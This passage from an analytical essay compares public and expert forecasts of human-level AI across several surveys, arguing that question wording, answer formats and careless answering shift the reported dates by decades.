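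The 54% for HLMI is in the middle of this list and matches the figure for water shortages to the nearest percentage point. Respondents may have had considered views on both topics that happened to agree, but it is more likely that people who have never thought about a question tend to answer near the middle of the scale. If so, the 54% mean for ten years partly reflects how people use the scale, and so does the year 2026, which is derived from it.

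The share of respondents who chose "very likely", the highest answer available, rose from 7% for a ten-year period to 41% for a 50-year period. Reluctance to commit can't fully explain the answers, because people who only wanted to avoid committing themselves would have stayed in the middle. Many Americans apparently did believe that HLMI was coming within their own or their children's lifetimes, but were much less sure about the next ten years.

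Respondents don't seem to have given early dates because they were hopeful about high-level machine intelligence. When Zhang and Dafoe asked about its long-run effect on humanity, 34% of respondents expected it to be harmful and 26% expected it to be good. The 34% includes the 12% of respondents who thought it could be extremely bad and possibly lead to human extinction. A degree in computing or engineering made only a modest difference to the forecasts.

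Some respondents were not paying much attention. The median respondent answered dozens of questions in 13 minutes. Early in the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked roughly 500 people which technologies on a list use robotics, and almost a third left out "industrial robots used in manufacturing". They found that people with unusual completion times were more likely to miss such obvious answers. In the HLMI question itself, 46 people called HLMI "very unlikely" to exist in 50 years, although only 29 had said the same about 20 years. A few of them may have expected civilisation to collapse before then, but careless answering is a simpler explanation. Careless answers spread over the whole scale would pull the mean for ten years towards 50%, so they could make a sceptical public look undecided.

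The earlier parts of the survey may have made powerful AI seem closer to respondents, a milder version of the problem with Walsh's newspaper article. The HLMI question came near the end, after ten minutes of material about AI. By then, respondents had read a short description of AI with five examples of what it could already do, drawn at random from a list that included translating over 100 languages and diagnosing skin cancer. They had also rated the dangers of AI surveillance and AI-assisted cyberattacks, and had read that an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China.

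We can check part of this effect, unlike with Walsh's article. Everyone read the opening lines about the arms race, but Zhang and Dafoe randomly divided the respondents into four groups and showed three of them an additional text. One text quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a third world war, and another quoted Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation. If dramatic claims about AI bring forecasts forward, the groups that read these warnings should have given higher probabilities of HLMI than the group that read no additional text. The data are public, so anyone can make the comparison.

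## The later surveys in which experts expect faster progress than the public

On most questions in LEAP's first three surveys, in 2025, the public expected less progress than experts did. The surveys of 2017 and 2018 had the opposite result.

The Forecasting Research Institute set up LEAP partly to find out whose forecasts prove accurate. Most of its questions are therefore about figures that can be checked in a specified year, such as the share of American taxi rides that will be driverless by the end of 2030. Few are directly about human-level AI. The Institute calls each monthly survey a wave and plans to run them for three years.

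### Who is on the panel

When the Forecasting Research Institute published its first results in November 2025, it had recruited 339 experts from four fields:

| Field | Experts | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 76 | 41 are professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions |
| AI industry | 76 | 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economics | 68 | 54 are professors |
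| AI policy | 119 | many work at think tanks and research groups such as Brookings, RAND and Epoch AI |

"Expert" has a broader meaning here than in the older surveys, which mostly questioned people who had published at AI and robotics conferences. More than half of LEAP's experts are economists or policy specialists. This probably matters little for the comparison with the public, because the four types of expert gave similar forecasts.

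The panel also has 60 superforecasters. Most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency.

Most of the 1,400 members of the public had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. The Institute weights their answers to match the US population. They are probably more careful than the people YouGov interviewed in 2018, but also less typical, since weighting cannot correct for how much they like long surveys.

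The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, though not everyone answers every month.

LEAP requires more work from its respondents than the older surveys did. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each wave, according to Murphy and colleagues, and wrote explanations that averaged 92 words. On many questions, they gave a low, a middle and a high estimate. The median expert's middle estimate was that generative AI will assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, and the low estimate was 9%. The low estimate is a 25th percentile, so the median expert saw a three-in-four chance that the share would be at least 9%.

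### Less progress in 48 forecasts out of 68

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the median expert with the median member of the public on every forecast where a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress. The public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of these forecasts and more in 21%. In the remaining 9%, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

These percentages must describe 68 forecasts, though the Institute doesn't give the number. It also compared the four types of expert with one another and counted 408 comparisons, and four types make six pairs. The public therefore predicted less progress in 48 forecasts, more in 14, and about the same in six, which also explains why the rounded percentages add up to 101. The 68 forecasts aren't all independent tests, because the Institute often asked about both 2030 and 2040 in the same question.

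Three of the larger differences were:

| Forecast | Starting level | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 4.1% in November 2024 | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars by the end of 2030 | 0.27% in late 2024 | 20% | 12% |
| Chance that AI will matter at least as much as a "technology of the century" by 2040 | not applicable | 63% | 43% |

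The first two forecasts are medians and the third is an average. "Technology of the century" is a level on a scale that the writer Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. Electricity and cars are at this level, and the printing press is one level higher.

The public expected large changes too. Going from 0.27% of rides to 12% would be a 44-fold increase in six years. The superforecasters expected only 8%, which was further from the experts' forecast than the public's was, so a low forecast isn't necessarily an uninformed one.

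The two groups also overlap a great deal. If we pick one expert and one member of the public at random, the expert is "16% more likely" than chance to have predicted faster progress. The expert therefore gives the faster forecast about 58% of the time if this means 16% more than an even chance, or 66% if it means 16 percentage points more. Walsh's survey found a difference of similar size in the other direction, where a random news reader marked more occupations as at risk than a random AI expert about 64% of the time.

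### Progress in AI or use of AI

Someone who expects AI to be able to do most office work by 2030 could still forecast that it will assist with only 10% of work hours, because employers may be slow to buy it or workers reluctant to use it. Researchers answering ESPAI were told to ignore such delays. Low forecasts for work hours and taxi rides therefore don't show that the public expects human-level AI to arrive late.

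Slow adoption can't explain the whole difference, though, because the two groups also disagreed about benchmark scores, which don't depend on adoption. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on a difficult mathematics benchmark by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%.

The public also seems to expect AI to have smaller effects than experts do, even when both groups assume the same technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth wave, from June and July 2026, in which panelists predicted how many people would die of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050. The median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The gap was smaller in the forecasts of both the public and the superforecasters.

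The public gave lower forecasts than experts for AI's harms as well as its benefits. Panelists in the ninth wave estimated the chance that AI will cause an event by the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If the public merely disliked AI, we would expect its forecasts to be low for benefits but high for harms.

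Murphy and colleagues also checked whether careless answers could explain the public's lower forecasts. They divided the public by how accurate each person's forecasts had been in other studies. If carelessness were lowering the public's forecasts, the less accurate group should have predicted less progress than the more accurate group, but neither group systematically predicted more than the other.

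However, an attentive person with no opinion may also give a low forecast. On the work-hours question, the Institute told all respondents that the current share was about 2%, an earlier estimate that it has since replaced with 4.1%. A person with no opinion might simply add a few points to that figure. In the 2018 survey, the same person would probably have chosen the middle of a probability scale, which implied an even chance of human-level AI within ten years. A lack of opinion could therefore look like an expectation of rapid progress in the 2018 survey and like scepticism on the work-hours question.

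### A date for AGI

In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI, the closest match to the older surveys. Its definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all of the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this agreement, assuming it happens. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050, with a quarter of the probability before about 2039 and three quarters before about 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, but the year 2047.

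To compare 2050 with the older surveys, we have to remove the assumption that AGI arrives this century. Suppose one person gave all of the median expert's answers. The chance that AGI arrives by a given year is then 0.8 multiplied by the chance under the assumption:

| AGI by | 2039 | 2050 | about 2057 | 2065 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming it arrives before 2100 | 25% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% | 100% |
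| Without that assumption | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% |

For the person's probability to reach 50% without the assumption, it must reach 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%, with the assumption. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065. If the probability rises evenly between those years, it reaches 62.5% in 2057.

This is only an illustration, because medians from different questions don't combine exactly. For example, on a panel of three, Ben might give AGI a 60% chance this century and 2040 as his year, Carla 80% and 2060, and Dev 95% and 2050. The panel's medians would be 80% and 2050, but no member gave both answers. To find the experts' true median without the assumption, the Institute would have to calculate a date for each person and take the median of those dates.

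The panelists were also predicting a vote on whether the technology qualifies, so someone who expected it in 2045, followed by five years of argument, should have answered 2050. Walsh and the Center for the Governance of AI asked about the machines themselves, so their respondents had no reason to allow for this delay.

The standard for AGI is also somewhat uncertain. A footnote in the Institute's summary describes AGI as a system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Beating the best human is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional, so anyone who had the footnote's definition in mind would give a later date.

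LEAP's summary gives AGI dates for the experts and superforecasters but not for the public, and the public's date is the number we most need for a comparison with Walsh's readers and the Americans surveyed in 2018. The summary shows that the public expects less from AI than experts do on a range of narrower questions, but it doesn't establish that the public now expects human-level AI later.

### Eight hours of software work

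One of those narrower questions does have a date for every group. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds four times out of five. In the same wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when this would reach eight hours, and how far it would get by the end of 2026:

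| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Median date for eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The public's date is seven years later than the experts' and nine years later than the superforecasters'. Experts gave a later date than superforecasters, although in the first three waves superforecasters had usually expected less progress than experts.

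The public, the experts and the superforecasters nearly agree about 2026, so the difference in their later dates is surprising. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so the public expected it to double to three hours in about eight months. Reaching eight hours takes another 1.4 doublings. The public's date allows at least ten years for these, or about seven years per doubling. The experts' answers imply nearly three years per doubling after 2026, and the superforecasters' imply roughly one.

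Progress could slow that sharply if companies ran out of money, electricity or ideas. But it seems more likely that most of the public answered the two questions without working out what one implied for the other. They had a recent figure to start from when they forecast 2026. For the eight-hour date, they had to judge how quickly the figure would grow over several years, and people tend to underestimate compound growth.

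Software is only one kind of work, so the public could expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks later than experts expect and still expect human-level AI sooner. It would be odd for one person to hold both beliefs, but less odd for a group whose members answer each question separately.

### The disputed scenario question

LEAP's most quoted result about the speed of AI came from a different type of question, in which first-wave panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. The Institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

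The experts had not given those probabilities. A blogger who writes as titotal set out the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The post distinguishes three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress by 2030?
- How likely is it that LEAP's panelists will decide that progress has been rapid?
- What percentage of the panelists will choose "rapid"?

The Institute asked the third question and reported the answers as if it had asked the first.

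Two invented forecasters, Ed and Farah, show how the same answer can reflect different beliefs. Ed is sure that AI will be impressive but patchy in 2030, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid progress. Farah sees a 25% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that 80% of the panel will choose "rapid", and otherwise expects only 4% to do so. Her average expectation is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4%, which is also 23%. Ed therefore sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid", while Farah sees a 25% chance.

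The mistake also appeared in *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Institute accepted the criticism and revised the report and the forum post. The 23% and the 28% are forecasts of how a vote will divide, not the chances that either scenario will come true. A copy on LessWrong still has the original wording, so people are likely to keep repeating the "23% chance".

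The correction doesn't affect the forecasts for work hours, driverless rides or eight-hour software tasks, where people predicted a quantity or a date. It doesn't apply to the AGI question either, because panelists gave a probability, although it was the probability of a vote.

### The same scenarios put to five groups

A separate survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), used similar scenarios and asked for probabilities. It covered economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the American public, and ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Several members of the research team also work on LEAP, so the two projects are not independent.

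Respondents estimated how likely each scenario was to be the one that a panel of experts would choose as the best match for AI at the end of 2030. The descriptions covered research, problem-solving, creative work, acting independently and robotics:

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
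- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. As in ESPAI, the researchers told respondents to ignore delays in adoption. The rapid scenario is therefore fairly close to the older definitions of human-level AI.

The average probabilities were:

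| Group | People | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 52 | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 401 | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Here the public did not expect clearly slower progress than the experts. It gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than any other group did, and it gave the slow scenario a slightly higher probability than the economists and AI specialists did. The AI specialists put the chance of at least moderate progress at about 62%, the economists at 61%, the public at 59% and the superforecasters at 55%.

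Karger and colleagues conclude that the differences between groups are small compared with the disagreement within them. The middle half of the AI specialists gave the slow scenario probabilities between about 17% and 60%. The groups' economic forecasts were also close. The public's median forecast for annual US growth in the five years to 2030 was 2.4%, and every other group's was 2.5%.

The public's 18% for rapid progress may reflect uncertainty more than expectation. Someone with no idea what AI will be like in 2030 could reasonably give each of the three scenarios a one-in-three chance. A few such people would raise the public's average for the rapid scenario and lower it for the moderate one, which is how the public differs from the experts in the table.

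The survey took an average of eight hours to complete. Of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted, 147 finished it, and 121 of those met the criteria for inclusion. The researchers recruited members of the public through an online research platform and did not weight their answers, so they advise against treating these results as representative of the whole population.

LEAP's own panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The median expert and the median member of the public both gave the rapid scenario 20%, and the median superforecaster gave it 15%. In Karger and colleagues' earlier survey, the public's median was similar, at 19%, but the experts' was only 10%. Their sample had a higher proportion of economists than LEAP's, but this can't fully explain the difference between the experts' forecasts, because LEAP's economists also gave 20% and theirs gave 10%. The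 two groups of economists may have differed in other ways, or LEAP's may have given higher forecasts because they were surveyed later.

The LEAP experts gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance by the end of 2030, which is hard to reconcile with the same panel's answers about AGI two months later. The median answers in that wave together implied a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, even though the AGI definition leaves out physical work, which the rapid scenario includes. Panelists could sincerely give both answers because the questions set different standards. A panelist could choose the rapid scenario for 2030 if it fitted better than the other two, even if AI fell well short of it. To agree that AGI exists, the same panelist would have to believe that AI had met the standard in every mainly non-physical occupation.

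## How wording and answer format move the date

Different standards seem to have shifted the LEAP experts' forecasts by about nine years, so wording may also explain much of the gap between experts and the public.

Results vary even more between surveys of the public. The median American in a 2023 survey expected human-level AI in five years, while the median Swede in a 2024 survey expected that machines would never do all jobs as well as people.

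### Five years or never

The American figure comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), run by a research group, the Sentience Institute. AIMS is mostly about whether people think AI can have feelings and how they think we should treat it. In a supplement from May to July 2023, the Institute also asked 1,099 US adults for dates (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*). The sample matched the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income.

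The question began "If you had to guess, how many years from now" and asked about the first AGI, the first human-level AI and the first superintelligence. Respondents could enter a number, say that it already existed, or say that it would never happen. Pauketat and colleagues left all three terms undefined on purpose, because they wanted to know what people made of the words themselves. A blog post, *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, gives the shares at the two ends:

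| | Already exists | Never | Median, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 34% | 2% | 2 years |
| Human-level AI | 23% | 4% | 5 years |
| Superintelligence | 24% | 3% | 5 years |

Many respondents seem to have had only a loose idea of the terms. A superintelligence would be more intelligent than people, so human-level AI should arrive before it or at the same time. Yet as many people thought superintelligence already existed as thought human-level AI did. AGI and human-level AI mean nearly the same thing to most specialists, but the public expected AGI three years earlier than human-level AI. Some people may have read "artificial general intelligence" as AI in general, or thought of ChatGPT, which had come out about six months before the survey.

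The "already exists" answers count as zero years and pull the medians down. A similar AIMS question about sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel happiness or suffering, shows how large this effect can be. An earlier paper on the survey, *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), reports a median of ten years among people who expected sentient AI in the future. Counting the 20% who thought it already existed as zero lowered the median to five years. Leaving out "never" matters much less here, because few people chose it.

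In Sweden that answer decides everything. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take part between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did so, online or on paper. The survey first asked whether AI would lead to machines that could do "all types of jobs" as well as people. Respondents could answer only that it will or that it will not. Those who said it will then chose a period:

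| Under 1 year | 1–5 years | 6–10 years | 11–15 years | 16–20 years | Over 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 4.1% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 71.6% |

The dated answers add up to only 28.3%, so the median answer is "never". The row covers 938 people, but the other 88 could not have changed this result. Even if all of them had named a date, only about 34% of the sample would have done so. A bigger worry is that three-quarters of the people invited did not take part and may have had other views.

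In this row, the most common answer was six to ten years away, and only 5.4% chose more than 20 years. That doesn't match the paper's abstract, which says that Swedes projected developments like AGI "beyond 20 years".

The two surveys also treat "never" differently. The Sentience Institute left it out of its American medians. Leaving it out of the Swedish answers too moves the median from "never" to about 11 years, or 2035. That figure describes only the 28% of Swedish respondents who expect human-level AI to arrive at all, while the American medians describe 96% or more of the sample.

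### One set of beliefs, three answers

The Swedish yes-or-no question counts any probability below one half as "never". For example, a respondent who sees a 30% chance that machines will do all jobs within ten years, and a 45% chance that they ever will, would count as "never".

Gustav would tell the Swedish researchers that AI will not reach human level, because he thinks that slightly more likely than not, and they would count him under "never". In the 2018 American survey, he would have chosen "somewhat unlikely" for the next ten years, which the survey counted as 30%. AIMS would have asked him to guess a number of years, and he might reasonably have said seven or eight, because most of the chance he sees falls within the next ten years. His view is the same each time, but the Swedish survey makes him look like a firm sceptic and AIMS makes him look as if he expects human-level AI very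 soon.

AIMS contains a rough test of this on real people. In its main 2023 survey of 1,169 US adults, reported by Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, the same respondents answered two questions about sentient AI. One asked for a number of years, with "already" and "never" as alternatives. The other asked whether AI could ever be sentient and allowed "not sure":

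| | Number-of-years question | Yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI exists, will exist or could exist | 90.0% | 38.2% |
| Never | 10.0% | 23.8% |
| Not sure | not offered | 38.0% |

Fewer than four in ten people said that AI could be sentient, but nine in ten gave a date for when it will be. The difference in wording should have had the opposite effect, since it is easier to agree that AI *could* be sentient than that it *will* be. Anthis and colleagues warn against comparing the two results directly, partly because only the yes-or-no question allowed "not sure". That difference matters here because most people who are unsure supply a date when they have to guess.

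Sentience is different from human-level AI. Swedes and Americans also answered different questions, so some of the difference between the two countries could reflect a real difference in opinion. But the AIMS respondents were all Americans surveyed in the same few weeks, and changing the answer format still moved the share answering "never" from 10% to 24%.

The Swedish wording also sets a hard standard. The question covers "all types of jobs", so someone who thinks machines could do most jobs but can't imagine a robot midwife has to answer "will not". This may explain the odd result that more Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than machines that could do every job (28.4%). They were not dismissive of AI in general, since 82.6% expected it to bring very significant medical advances.

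### A poll that supplied a description

If vague terms were the main reason for early dates in AIMS, a detailed definition should produce later ones. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives some evidence on this. It reports a poll of 2,000 US adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development. In the poll, 49% expected "expert-level AI" within two years and 49% expected "superhuman AI" within five.

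*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a slide deck by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, reproduces the descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI. Expert-level AI pursues complex goals independently and performs as well as skilled human experts "across a wide range of tasks", such as running a scientific research project from start to finish, treating patients as well as a specialist doctor, and carrying out a business plan over several years. Superhuman AI far exceeds the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks.

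These standards are demanding, but the Americans who read them gave early dates. They could choose answers from "already exists" to "more than 20 years", or pick "never" or "not sure", so nobody had to guess. The Institute calls its 49% a majority, which is wrong for the whole sample but would be right for the people who had an opinion if more than about 2% said they were not sure.

Besides defining the terms, the descriptions told respondents that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were "actively working to develop" expert-level AI, and that many AI researchers believe superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks. Respondents with no view of their own could have based their dates on these claims. But Bryson Gillette reports that few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

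In a separate question about how development will go, 75% thought companies would develop expert-level AI, 15% thought something would prevent it, and 10% were unsure. By comparison, 28% of Swedes expected machines to do all jobs. The gap may partly reflect different opinions of AI in the two countries, but the wording also differs, since AI that can do "a wide range of tasks" could still be unable to do many jobs.

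### Tasks and occupations

The public surveys differ in country, year, definition and format, so it is hard to tell how much each difference affects the forecast dates. The surveys of AI researchers make this easier to judge, because the ESPAI teams asked different members of the same population different versions of a question.

In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers about HLMI, which covers every task, and 774 about the full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. Adamczewski gives the raw medians behind the two forecasts:

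| | Every task | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast reaches 10% | 2027 | 2037 |
| Combined forecast reaches 50% | 2047 | 2116 |
| Median number of years to a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Median chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The two dates for a 50% chance are 69 years apart, though logically they should be close together. An occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, which has been more than 60 years in all three rounds of the survey.

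They point out that the definitions were not the only difference. Only the task question told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Somebody who has just thought of such a job will probably give a late date for automating all occupations.

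Adamczewski treats the two versions as framings of one question and combines the answers, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. This avoids picking whichever date suits an argument. But 2073 falls between two very different sets of answers, and it may match few researchers' views. In a footnote, he acknowledges that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than merely divided.

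Most people who cite these forecasts give only the earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either forecast. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the date for occupations.

The choice of question affects any comparison with the public. The Americans in AIMS expected human-level AI in 2028, 19 years before the researchers' date for tasks and 88 years before their date for occupations. The median Swede expected it never to arrive. Depending on which public survey and expert question a writer chose, they could report that the public expects human-level AI a little earlier than the experts, almost a century earlier, or later.

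Fors Connolly and colleagues note that their question resembles the one researchers were asked about occupations, and that this wording may have made Swedes more sceptical. On those two questions, the Swedes' median date for machines doing all jobs was later than the researchers'. But 23% of Swedes expected this within 20 years, while at least 85% of the researchers who got the fixed-year question put the chance of it at 30% or less, so a larger share of Swedes thought it likely to happen soon. Part of this difference comes from the stricter standard in the researchers' question, which also required the machines to be cheaper than people.

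Amateur forecasters are no more consistent. The post on AIMS lists several forecasts as of December 2023 from Metaculus, a website where users predict events. Users expected a weak form of AGI in October 2026 and superintelligence about two years later. On another question, which defined AGI more strictly, they expected it in August 2032, about four years after the date they gave for superintelligence.

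### Naming a year or naming a chance

Grace and colleagues randomly assign respondents one of two question formats. The fixed-probability format asks for the year when a given probability will be reached, and the fixed-year format asks for the probability by a given year. In 2023, the combined forecast for AI being able to do every task reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probability format and 34 years in the fixed-year format, so the format alone doubled the forecast wait.

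The effect appears even for a job that everyone understands, as Adamczewski shows with retail salespeople. The median researcher who got the fixed-year form gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043. Among those asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

Nobody has shown why this happens. One possibility is that the fixed-probability form presupposes that human-level AI will arrive. Respondents say when the chance will be 10%, 50% and 90%, so anyone who answers as instructed has already accepted that it is nearly certain to come. In the fixed-year form, respondents can answer zero, and at least 15% of researchers gave no chance of machines doing every task within ten years.

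The public in the 2018 American survey answered only fixed-year questions, so matching the formats would widen its 35-year gap with the researchers.

In 2023, the fixed-year form put the 50% date about 1.4 times as far away as the 24 years given by the mixture of both forms. If the same ratio held in 2016, the researchers' 45 years would become about 64. Their date would then move from 2061 to roughly 2080, about 54 years after the public's 2026.

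If everyone had instead got the fixed-probability form, the researchers' date would move to about 2048. If the form halved the public's wait as it did the researchers', the public's date would move from 2026 to 2022, leaving a gap of 26 years. This second estimate is less reliable, because none of the public surveys compared here gave people both forms. The 26-year gap is close to the 22 years Walsh found when he gave both groups the fixed-probability form.

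So format can change the gap by decades, but on these estimates it doesn't remove it or reverse it.

### Answers that may mean "no idea"

The format could also affect the public and the experts differently. AI researchers have probably thought about the future of AI before the survey, while many other people haven't and have to form an answer using whatever cues they find in the question.

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that people often say "50%" to mean that they have no idea, not to give a probability.

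The published answers to the 2018 American survey allow a partial check on whether people who chose 50% to mean "no idea" raised the public's forecasts. About 20% of respondents chose the middle answer to the ten-year question. Removing them and the people who said they didn't know raises the mean slightly, from 54% to 55%. The answers on either side of the middle roughly balance, so the middle answers don't explain the high mean. People without a view may also have chosen the answers next to the middle, which this check can't detect. A better test would be to ask everyone who chose 50% whether they meant an even chance or no idea, but none of the surveys compared here did so.

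Experts also choose answers in the middle of the scale. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely AI was to take over most research and thereby soon make technological progress more than ten times faster. The median answer was "even chance", as in the two earlier rounds.

Leaving out an answer option can affect results as much as including a convenient one. In the Center's 2018 question, respondents could say "never" only by choosing "very unlikely" three times, and AIMS offered no "not sure" option for its dates. The sentient AI questions suggest that missing options have large effects on lay answers, though the Sentience Institute didn't design those questions as an experiment.

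The dates on offer could also influence the answers. A respondent may assume that the people who wrote the survey know the subject and chose a sensible range. The Swedish periods end at "more than 20 years", which makes 20 years look like a long time. Walsh's list goes up to 2100. Someone with no opinion who aims for the middle would say about ten years in Sweden and about 2050 in Walsh's survey. None of these surveys tested for this effect by giving half of the sample a longer list.

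Hints of this kind can't fully explain the public's early dates. AIMS had people type a number into an empty box, and half of them still expected human-level AI within five years. Its date questions also didn't ask for a probability, so nobody could have answered 50% to mean "no idea".

The Sentience Institute tested how wording affects the public's answers on AI policy, but not on dates. In the 2023 supplement, 71% of respondents with an opinion agreed that they supported regulation to slow AI down, and 37% agreed that they opposed it. The total exceeds 100%, so some people must have agreed with both statements. Wording made little difference to support for a six-month pause in AI development, which was 69% when the question included supporters' arguments and 66% when it included critics' arguments.

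### Why Walsh's gap survives

Wording can account for most of the disagreement between surveys. Depending on the question, the public can expect human-level AI in five years or never, and researchers' forecasts can shift by 69 years. If a public survey and an expert survey used different questions, the gap between their forecasts could be too large or too small by decades.

It can't account for Walsh's 22-year gap in the same way, because he gave the AI experts and the news readers the same question.

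Most of the effects that might influence lay people more than experts don't apply to Walsh's survey either. Walsh supplied the probabilities, so nobody could say "fifty-fifty" to mean "no idea", and he included "never" as an answer. His list of dates doesn't seem to have drawn the readers towards the middle, though it could still have influenced them more than the experts. The readers' median date for a 10% chance was 2026, so a large share of them must have chosen 2025, the earliest year available, and some might have chosen an earlier year if he had listed one.

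People can still interpret the same words differently. A roboticist who reads "most human professions" may think of plumbers and nurses, whose work robots do badly. A news reader may think of office workers, or of the poker players in the article they had just read. Walsh could have found out by asking respondents which professions they had in mind. If the two groups did picture different jobs, that would explain some of the 22-year gap, but the cause would be what each group knew about AI and had recently read rather than the wording of the question.

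Surveys that ask AI specialists and the public the same question don't always find a gap. Walsh found a wide one, but Karger and colleagues found almost none when they asked both groups about progress by 2030. These results don't contradict each other, because Karger and colleagues asked about different things over a much shorter period. But each survey asked both groups the same question, so any explanation of why the gaps differ has to include who answered and when.

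## Whether knowing more about AI changes the forecast

Experts know more about AI than the public does, which may explain why the two groups' forecasts differ. If it does, we should see a smaller gap of the same kind within each group. Members of the public who know more about AI should give dates closer to the researchers', and experts who build AI systems should give different dates from experts who only study their effects.

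### Degrees and self-ratings

In the 2018 American survey, 195 of the 2,000 respondents had a degree in computer science or engineering. The Center for the Governance of AI reports their forecasts separately. The table also includes forecasts for 2030, 2040 and 2070 from machine learning researchers who answered a similar question in 2019.

| Chance of HLMI within about | No such degree | Computing or engineering degree | Researchers, 2019 |
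|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | median 54%, mean 55% | median 50%, mean 48% | 5% |
| 20 years | median 70%, mean 71% | median 70%, mean 67% | 18% |
| 50 years | median 88%, mean 81% | median 73%, mean 69% | 63% |

The means are a better guide than the medians here, because 54% is again the average that Zhang and Dafoe assigned to people who said they didn't know.

Respondents with a technical degree were slightly more cautious. Their mean forecast for the next ten years was 7 percentage points below everyone else's, while the researchers' was 50 points below. At 20 years, the difference between respondents with and without a technical degree was only 4 points, which could be due to chance in a group of 195.

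At 50 years, other Americans were 18 points away from the researchers, and the degree holders were 12 points closer. This is weaker evidence that knowledge matters than it looks, because the degree holders' mean rose by only two points between 20 and 50 years. Taken literally, they thought that if HLMI didn't arrive by 2038, it would be very unlikely to arrive in the following 30 years. Some of them may have believed that, but a few careless answers in a small group could have the same effect.

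A degree is also a poor measure of how much someone knows about AI. The 195 could include civil engineers and people who graduated in the 1970s.

Before asking for any forecasts, Fors Connolly and colleagues had their Swedish respondents rate their own knowledge of AI and its possible impact on society, from "no knowledge at all" to "very good knowledge". The correlation between this rating and the forecast date for machines doing all jobs was 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For superintelligent machines beyond human control, the correlation was 0.14, so people who rated their knowledge higher tended to give slightly later dates.

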